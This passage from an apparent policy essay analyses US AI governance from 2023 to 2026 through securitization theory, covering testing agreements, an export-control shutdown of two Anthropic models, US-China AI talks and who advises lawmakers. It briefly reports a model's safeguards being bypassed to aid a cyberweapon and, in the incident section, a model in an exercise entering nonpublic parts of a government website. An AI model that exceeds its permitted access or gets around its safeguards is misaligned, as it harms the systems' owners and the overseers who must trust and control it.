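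Concern about losing control of AI remained after the change. Ten days later, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what their developers intend. The AI Now Institute objected to the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organization because it thought security weaknesses in frontier models made them dangerous for military use.

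In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk), accusing the previous administration of using a security label to justify ordinary regulation. Critics of the race framing usually make the same accusation against officials like him. But he kept much of the security work. He planned to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), and he added foreign influence through rivals' AI systems to the center's work.

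Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. He was right about the priorities, but testing expanded. Biden's institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 the renamed center, CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

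Research on dangers that officials could call security threats therefore continued or grew, while work on bias lost priority. This supports the view that calling safety work a security matter protects it. But other factors may also explain the pattern, since the Trump administration opposed anti-discrimination programs everywhere and more capable models gave the testers more to do. The testing is also voluntary and mostly unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI found something serious or whether a company changed its plans because of it.

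### Thirty days of access, then a shutdown

Trump's June 2026 order on "covered frontier models" gave the government early access to new models on security grounds, but lobbying made the order weaker than first proposed. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House dropped an earlier version after companies complained of overregulation, and that an outline had asked for 90 days of access instead of 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) judged the final order more favorable to industry.

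The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that several of the order's tasks resemble those in the order Trump had revoked. It describes a move from "AI safety", such as making AI systems follow human values, to "AI security", such as protection against cyberattacks.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
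| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those that do well enough on classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| What companies do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May offer 30 days of early access |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Other aims | Protect workers, privacy and civil rights | Protect American technology from theft |

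The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the 30-day period was too short to find the risks. The administration soon showed it was willing to go beyond voluntary measures.

By Anthropic's account, reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The letter told it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

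The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness and a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

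The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported that Commerce relied partly on a provision of the 2018 export control law covering emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on its power to tell a single company that it needs a license. Rozenshtein doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members also doubted that existing law covered it.

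The government lifted the controls on 30 June, an outcome that *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (Insurance Journal, 2026) observed that the administration had moved to license AI models just after ruling out doing so.

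This episode is strong evidence against the idea that race talk always frees American companies from control. A government that put speed above everything would not have held back two of the country's best models for 18 days, as the administration did. The episode still fits the securitization prediction, which allowed for state power to grow where officials see a foreign threat, because the order was aimed at foreign users. Under the coalition framework, the administration's abandonment of its own policy within ten days needs an explanation. One possibility is the shock of models that had become much better at hacking, though hostility toward Anthropic may have played a part. Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly planned no such controls on other models with similar abilities.

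Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had proposed letting the government block models that independent testers found unacceptably risky, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In the letter, the government claimed the power to block models without requiring independent testing or including those protections. Companies that want a licensing law have a stronger case after June 2026, because the alternative may be licensing by unpublished letter.

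### The slowdown that the president refused

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Google among the companies whose leaders supported a coordinated slowdown. Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He answered that the United States was leading China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted the need for some guardrails without naming any, and argued that winning would itself help with the risks. He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

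Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some safety measures" but warned that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development. Neither proposed a specific rule.

Superville and Tang reported that Sacks told the executives they did not need the government, because they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. The companies do set their own pace. But a company that stops alone risks losing customers, which is one ordinary reason for wanting a rule that binds everyone. Another is that competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

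This is the episode in which the race claim is most likely to have been the actual cause of weak regulation. Lobbying against regulation usually explains weak rules, but here the leaders of several large developers asked for restraint, and President Trump refused, giving the race as his reason. There were other pressures against restraint, however. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger, and Nvidia sells more chips when its customers hurry. Trump had also opposed restrictions on AI on grounds of economic growth.

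On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and other executives. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that they signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", promised never to stifle the technology and added, "we're leading by a lot". Amodei had argued in 2023 that a large lead would give the country room to impose safety standards, but Trump treated the lead as a reason not to impose them.

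The companies still slowed down voluntarily in some cases. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. Nobody outside OpenAI could require it to halt a future rollout for the same reason.

### The bills and the new Congress

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that senators were negotiating in September. The bill would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had published a draft in June that would override state laws for three years. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption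 of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require companies to evaluate certain systems before using them.

None of these had become law by early December, while the chip provisions aimed at China were on their way into the defense bill. Securitization theory predicts this contrast. But Congress has also failed to regulate technology companies where no foreign rival was involved. A national privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, partly because Californians feared that it would weaken their own state's law. A successor bill failed in 2024. That year the Senate passed a bill on children's safety online by 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it. The race claim therefore explains the success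 of the chip measures much better than the failure of the safety rules.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Investors reacted to the results by selling $2.5 trillion of technology stocks within days. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, so Democrats could ask for the June letter to Anthropic or the text of the September accord.

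Passing a law is harder. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules, and sees this as a chance for a modest law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats cannot reach without many Republicans. The most likely bargain trades the single national standard that the industry wants for the binding tests or power to block models that safety advocates want. Trump has already used such a power against Anthropic for national security reasons. His reaction to a bill that let officials use it to prevent accidents, with no foreign enemy involved, would test the securitization prediction more directly than anything in the record so far.

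## What the framing did to international coordination

In September 2026, the usual objection to an AI slowdown was that China would keep going. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" therefore asked for international tools as well as an American pause. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would answer the objection, but governments reach such agreements only when they see a shared interest to protect.

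### Security claims on behalf of more than one country

In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver conceded that the Copenhagen School had looked mainly at states. States can easily present one another as threats, while people who speak for the whole world struggle to find an audience. A defense minister has an army, a budget and voters who may already distrust the neighbors, and no one holds a similar office for humanity. Buzan and Wæver still thought that security claims made on behalf of groups larger than one state were important. They called this macrosecuritization, in which many national conflicts become part of a single struggle. During the Cold War, governments on several continents treated local rebels as agents of world communism.

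Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about AI on behalf of "the free world", which makes China the enemy. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on behalf of everyone: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. They could all agree because the statement named no enemy and asked for no particular measure, but for the same reason it committed nobody to anything. Fourteen months later, Altman wrote that there was "no third option" between democratic and authoritarian AI.

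Scientists from both countries went into more detail at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio, Zhang and others began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to register powerful models, report incidents to one another and prepare joint emergency plans.

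Other unofficial talks had been running for longer. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, the former cyber diplomat, draws on seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. He and his host discuss both sides' shared concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The participants in these meetings could not order anyone to act, so Floyd would call their appeals securitizing requests.

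### Why rivalry usually wins

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against threats to human survival. He found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete, according to the dissertation abstract reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Only the great powers can act for humanity, because there is no world government to do it. When they are rivals, each is likely to judge a proposal for shared safety by its effect on the balance of power.

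The early history of the atomic bomb fits this account. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control dangerous atomic work in every country. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Both governments said atomic war would be a catastrophe, but they could not agree on who would have bombs in the meantime. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

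Sears's explanation risks being circular, because agreement among the great powers is nearly the same thing as the success it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by measuring rivalry separately, for instance by military spending or the number of crises. They would also have to allow for degrees of rivalry, since Washington and Moscow signed treaties on nuclear tests in 1963 and on biological weapons in 1972 while both were still adding to their missile forces.

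In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) reply to Sears by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Someone who claims to speak for humanity may be extending their own government's reach. American officials suspect this of China, which has proposed a new international organization for AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave China similar grounds for suspicion in May 2026. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he planned to set rules based on "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then extend them to the world.

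### When protecting the nation protects everyone

National and shared security sometimes require the same policy. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), which is about nuclear weapons, defines existential security as protection against the collapse of advanced civilization. Existential security overlaps with national security, whose main purpose is survival, because a war that destroyed civilization would defeat both. Lewis-Jones thinks "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, makes nuclear powers reluctant to disarm. A country that sees itself as the world's technological leader might resist limits on AI for a similar reason.

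Biological weapons show when the overlap is large enough to change policy. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them without waiting for a treaty. They were unreliable in battle, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and American research might have shown poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, but Nixon's decision still made sense because he had given up little and the benefit did not depend on Soviet compliance.

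Safeguards that stop an AI model from helping to make a pathogen have the same two advantages. The developer loses few customers and the country loses almost no military strength, and the safeguards reduce the danger even if other governments do nothing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells described this route to joint action. The US government also has a selfish reason to want such safeguards in Chinese models, since anyone can download many of them. The Chinese government has the same reason to care about American models, because an epidemic that began in the United States would reach China.

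Trump accepted part of this argument. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected international control of AI itself.

A government that accepted limits on how fast AI advances would give up something valuable, because the research that makes a model more dangerous also makes it better at writing software and planning supplies. It would also gain much less if its rival cheated. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers take more risks the more they dread a rival's success. Rival governments' interests therefore overlap most on preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists, and least on the slowdown that the companies' employees wanted.

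### China's own security claims

Like the United States, China has treated AI as a security matter. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government used security language to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traced the appeal of this language to old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Communist Party's concern about keeping power, and tension with the United States. He also thought it could undermine China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by making its industry more nationalistic and inward-looking.

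Zeng's argument weakens the idea that the race exists only in American speeches. It also differs from the usual American picture of China, because much of the security language he studied was aimed at a domestic audience. An official in Washington who reads that AI is vital to China's security may take it as a threat, even if the writer mainly wanted a provincial governor to spend more on laboratories. Chinese officials can misread speeches to Congress in the same way. Zeng published before the 2022 chip controls, which gave Beijing a more direct reason to see American AI policy as hostile.

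China's leaders also claim to speak for humanity when it suits them. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how the People's Republic has aligned itself with claims of this kind, including those about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate, and how this affected its politics at home and abroad. Xi Jinping's calls to keep AI under human control continue that practice. They may be sincere, but China gives up little by making them while the United States refuses to join in, and they make Washington look like the obstacle.

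### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025

The British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. The United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether by design or by accident. Of the texts from this period, the declaration came closest to a macrosecuritization (the framing of an issue as a threat to all humanity) that both great powers accepted. But it required nothing of them, and China did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed with companies to test new models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

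Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after Bletchley. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The congressional commission had recommended this promise, but neither leader offered a way to verify it.

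The United States and China also cooperated easily at the United Nations when neither had to give anything up. In 2024 China cosponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States cosponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

The Paris summit in February 2025 ended this period. About 60 countries, including France, Germany, Japan and China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States, which objected to the idea of global rules, refused to sign shortly after JD Vance gave a speech against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, because its government thought the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

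### Trump, Xi and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Their argument does not require either country to stop competing. Bessent also tied the talks to competition, telling CNBC that he did not think they would be happening if China were ahead.

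Bessent's language grew harsher as the next summit approached. In June, he called a Chinese lead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 9 September, Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quoted his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Less than two weeks later, he was negotiating an alert system with Chinese officials. The two countries held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), a state newspaper's report on a ministry briefing.

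Xi came to the White House on 24 September and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings that AI might threaten humanity. Trump had also rejected global control of AI in his speech to the UN that month.

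The White House announced the regular dialogue and the incident channel a day later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Kratsios's warning that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Americans also said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry kept calling the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). China's government did welcome the talks, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

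Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two governments would guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between their systems. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Each would also promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. It also reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails when he agreed to the alert system, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

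#### What would count as an incident

The two governments have not said which incidents they would report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. These gaps matter because the hardest cases are ambiguous. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal exercise got into nonpublic parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the ministry's security staff would see an American intrusion where the developer saw an accident. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, argues that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

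An alert could prevent that mistake, and Cold War rivals used similar arrangements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They made the promise because they were enemies with weapons ready to launch. But countries don't always use the channels they have. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

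A government that reports an AI incident also reveals what its developers' models can do. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, therefore suggested starting with technical information that isn't sensitive.

### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account by the news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks, and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is a general aim rather than a measure on AI.

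At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese ministry's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but BigGo is an aggregator, and neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentioned one.

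The governments had promised another session of the dialogue by the end of November. They had not announced a date two days before the leaders met, and neither government appears to have published any result since. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the session, or officials may have met privately.

Analysts in the Reuters story *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (AsiaOne, 2026) saw few concrete gains for Trump on any subject. One of them, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen, thought Beijing's goal had been to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results in farm trade could build trust.

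A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access that month, while Bessent was leading the AI talks. New chip measures had also accompanied earlier meetings.

| Meeting | What Washington and Beijing accepted on AI | American chip measure closest in time |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A joint declaration, with other countries, on serious risks | Tighter controls two weeks earlier |
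| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks, with no joint statement | Canceled licenses for sales to Huawei one week earlier |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Limits on memory for AI chips two weeks later |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Limits on remote access in November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More communication, with no published mechanism | New limits took effect the same day |

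Washington issued so many chip rules in these years that some would have fallen close to any given date. But the record shows that Washington did not delay the controls because of talks, and that China kept taking part despite the controls.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Like the signers of the 2023 statement, Burnham spoke for humanity, but he also leads a government that can present a text to both Trump and Xi.

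The three governments already use similar words. Xi wants AI "always under human control", and Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because each government would have to let outsiders examine companies it regards as national assets. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a text, and the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI. Britain's position is also awkward, because it refused to sign the Paris declaration and Burnham has put international principles ahead of a British AI law.

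### What the talks mean for the theory

Securitization theory led to the prediction that agreements with China would be few and narrow, and that softer language would come first. The agreements have been few and narrow, but whether softer language came first depends on whether one counts Washington's tone toward China in general or its tone on AI. The general tone had softened since the two leaders struck a trade truce in South Korea in 2025, while the tone on AI hardened until days before the September agreement. The prediction about language was too vague because it didn't specify which tone counted, so a researcher could choose whichever one fit after the event.

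The theory also implied that Washington would cooperate mainly with allies. It sometimes did, as when the British and American testing centers examined a Chinese model together. But it also rejected a declaration that many of its allies had signed, and then set up a regular dialogue with its main rival. Trump's hostility to international bodies explains the rejection at least as well as the race does. He had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, and neither decision concerned AI.

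Talks led by a government that rejects new guardrails neither refute the theory nor strongly support it, because even enemies agree to set up incident channels. Such a channel is compatible with almost any degree of hostility short of war, so it is little evidence of how far Washington has securitized AI. The theory rules out only binding limits on development while China remains the named enemy, and Trump's administration was unlikely to agree to binding limits with anyone.

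The advocacy coalition framework did somewhat better. It led to the correct predictions that cooperation would start with technical subjects such as testing and accident reporting, and that leaders might agree to it while still calling each other rivals. The scientists who met in Venice had asked for incident reporting two years before Trump and Xi accepted it, but there is no evidence that Bessent, who negotiated it alongside tariffs, took the idea from them.

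The framework also holds that broader limits need a stalemate that hurts both sides, but neither government seems to be in one. Reuters described the relationship as a holding pattern, "where Beijing likes it", and Trump believes the United States is "leading by a lot".

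## Who gets a voice in AI policy

People can have a voice in AI policy by being present when officials discuss a decision, by influencing the decision, or by seeing the evidence behind it. They often have one of these without the others.

Securitization theory predicts that as the claim that countries are in an AI race spreads, security officials and companies whose products count as national assets will gain a voice, and unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates will lose theirs. The coalition framework predicts that access will change when a different coalition takes office.

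### The commission's members and their investments

Seven of the fifteen members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came from technology companies or firms that invest in them. None of the fifteen represented a union, a civil rights group or a consumer group.

Several members' companies stood to profit from the commission's advice, as Winters (2022) points out in *Playing Both Sides*. Winters worked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt, the commission's chair, filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than any other member's, and the government withheld all of it from EPIC. Schmidt's investments included Rebellion Defense, which develops AI to sell to the military.

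According to Slashdot's summary of a CNBC report, the commission drafted legislation that became law and sent billions of dollars to an industry in which Schmidt, its chair, was investing. His spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found that Schmidt had also asked the commission to help choose people for personal meetings in China while he was warning officials about Chinese AI. Federal ethics rules barred him from using staff time for personal purposes.

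Schmidt's holdings were a problem because nobody outside the government could compare them with his advice while Congress was acting on it. They do not show that he was insincere, since someone who expects AI to decide national power has good reason to invest in it.

Schmidt had advised the White House on science since 2009, so his access did not come from the claim that nations are in an AI race. But the claim gave him more power, because as chair of a security commission he could send Congress draft laws rather than only recommend policies as one of many science advisers.

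### The lawsuit over the commission's records

In September 2019 EPIC asked the commission for its records and for advance notice of its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks later. A commentator quoted in Lawfare complained that outsiders knew only that "appointed people met to discuss these very topics".

In December 2019, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had to obey the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's existing records. The government then argued that the commission could not also be an advisory committee. A 1972 law requires such committees to hold open meetings, include people with differing views and publish their records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump*. In *Electronic Privacy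 Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), McFadden compared the commission to the two-faced Roman god Janus and held that both laws applied.

The commission then had to hold public meetings and hand over thousands of pages, according to EPIC (2021), which settled the case in July 2021. The ruling on meetings came in June 2020, more than a year after the commission started work and nine months before its final report.

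The records EPIC obtained through its lawsuit showed what outside groups had told the commissioners. According to Winters, one presentation described AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was too slow to adopt the technology. Another proposed combining psychology and AI to assess people through video interviews and monitor their behavior. The lawsuit did not give EPIC much influence over the commission's conclusions. EPIC urged the commission to recommend "express, binding limits" on AI, but the safeguards in the final report covered only the government's own use.

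### The Senate forums and the Homeland Security board

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private forums on AI between September and December 2023. They published the guests' names and written statements but kept reporters out. Senator Josh Hawley refused to attend the opening session, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a board to advise it on the safety of AI in power grids, airports and other essential services.

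| Body | Current or former executives and investors | Union, civil rights and civil liberties leaders | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security commission, 2018 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| First Senate forum, September 2023 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 22 |

Executives held about half the seats or more each time. The number of union and civil rights leaders rose after 2018, while the claim of an AI race was spreading in Washington, which counts against the securitization prediction. The change of government in 2021 better explains the increase, because these groups were allies of the Democrats who chose the members.

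Access narrowed again under Trump. In January 2025 his administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the AI board. The guests reporters named at the White House lunch of September 2026 were company executives. A lunch is only roughly comparable to a formal board, but the change of president affected who had access more clearly than the race claim had.

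Labor and civil rights leaders were invited to take part but gained little influence. The guests at the first forum included Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a plan that adopted the commission's research target but proposed few new binding rules. Civil society groups objected in a "shadow report" that the senators had put the industry's wishes ahead of protecting the public.

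The 1972 law did not require Schumer or Homeland Security to open these meetings. It does not cover Congress, and Biden had created the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 law. The Democrats who broadened the membership could therefore keep the discussions private, and did so.

### Who pays the advisers

Members of Congress have small staffs, and outside groups offer them experts at no cost. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid fellows to work on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had started CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who in 2018 had criticized talk of an AI race, ran Horizon.

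Critics told Politico that the fellows turned lawmakers' attention toward human extinction and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that the program helped the leading companies, since licenses for powerful models would burden newcomers most. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of those companies. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon operated independently, and Horizon said it did not choose fellows for their views on catastrophic risk.

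That December, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and that its staff had helped draft Biden's AI order. The order's requirement that companies report on their largest models closely matched RAND's advice. This is stronger evidence of influence than the fellowships provide, because it links particular advisers to a particular rule.

Companies and their former executives paid for advisers too. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others helped fund a science association's AI fellows in Senate offices. Winters recounts that Schmidt's philanthropic organization indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. Such programs supply knowledge that Congress badly needs, but no foundation or company was paying on this scale for advisers who study workplace surveillance or housing discrimination.

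### Ten thousand comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 comments and published them that April, including those from companies. Most of the comments came from individuals, many of them artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work without permission.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did in July 2025 |
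|---|---|---|
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Left it out, though Trump backed it in his speech launching the plan |
| Consent or payment for artists and writers | Many individuals | Left it out |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | Told agencies to steer money away from states with strict laws |
| Tighter chip controls and government tests for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic | Adopted parts of both |
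| Protection from discrimination by AI | Civil rights groups | Told officials to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidance on AI risk |
| Protection for workers | Unions | Offered training and research on job losses |

The plan matched the companies' requests much more closely than those of the artists or the civil rights groups, but that does not prove that the companies' comments persuaded anyone. Trump had promised lighter regulation before he asked for comments, and the call for comments invited ideas for strengthening American dominance. Getting a request into the plan also did not guarantee action. The plan promised the stricter chip controls that Anthropic had sought, but in the same month Trump reversed his ban on selling the H20 to China.

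More than 90 labor, consumer, civil rights and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House launched its own plan. The White House had already finished writing by then, so the groups were addressing reporters and voters.

### Whether Congress follows the public

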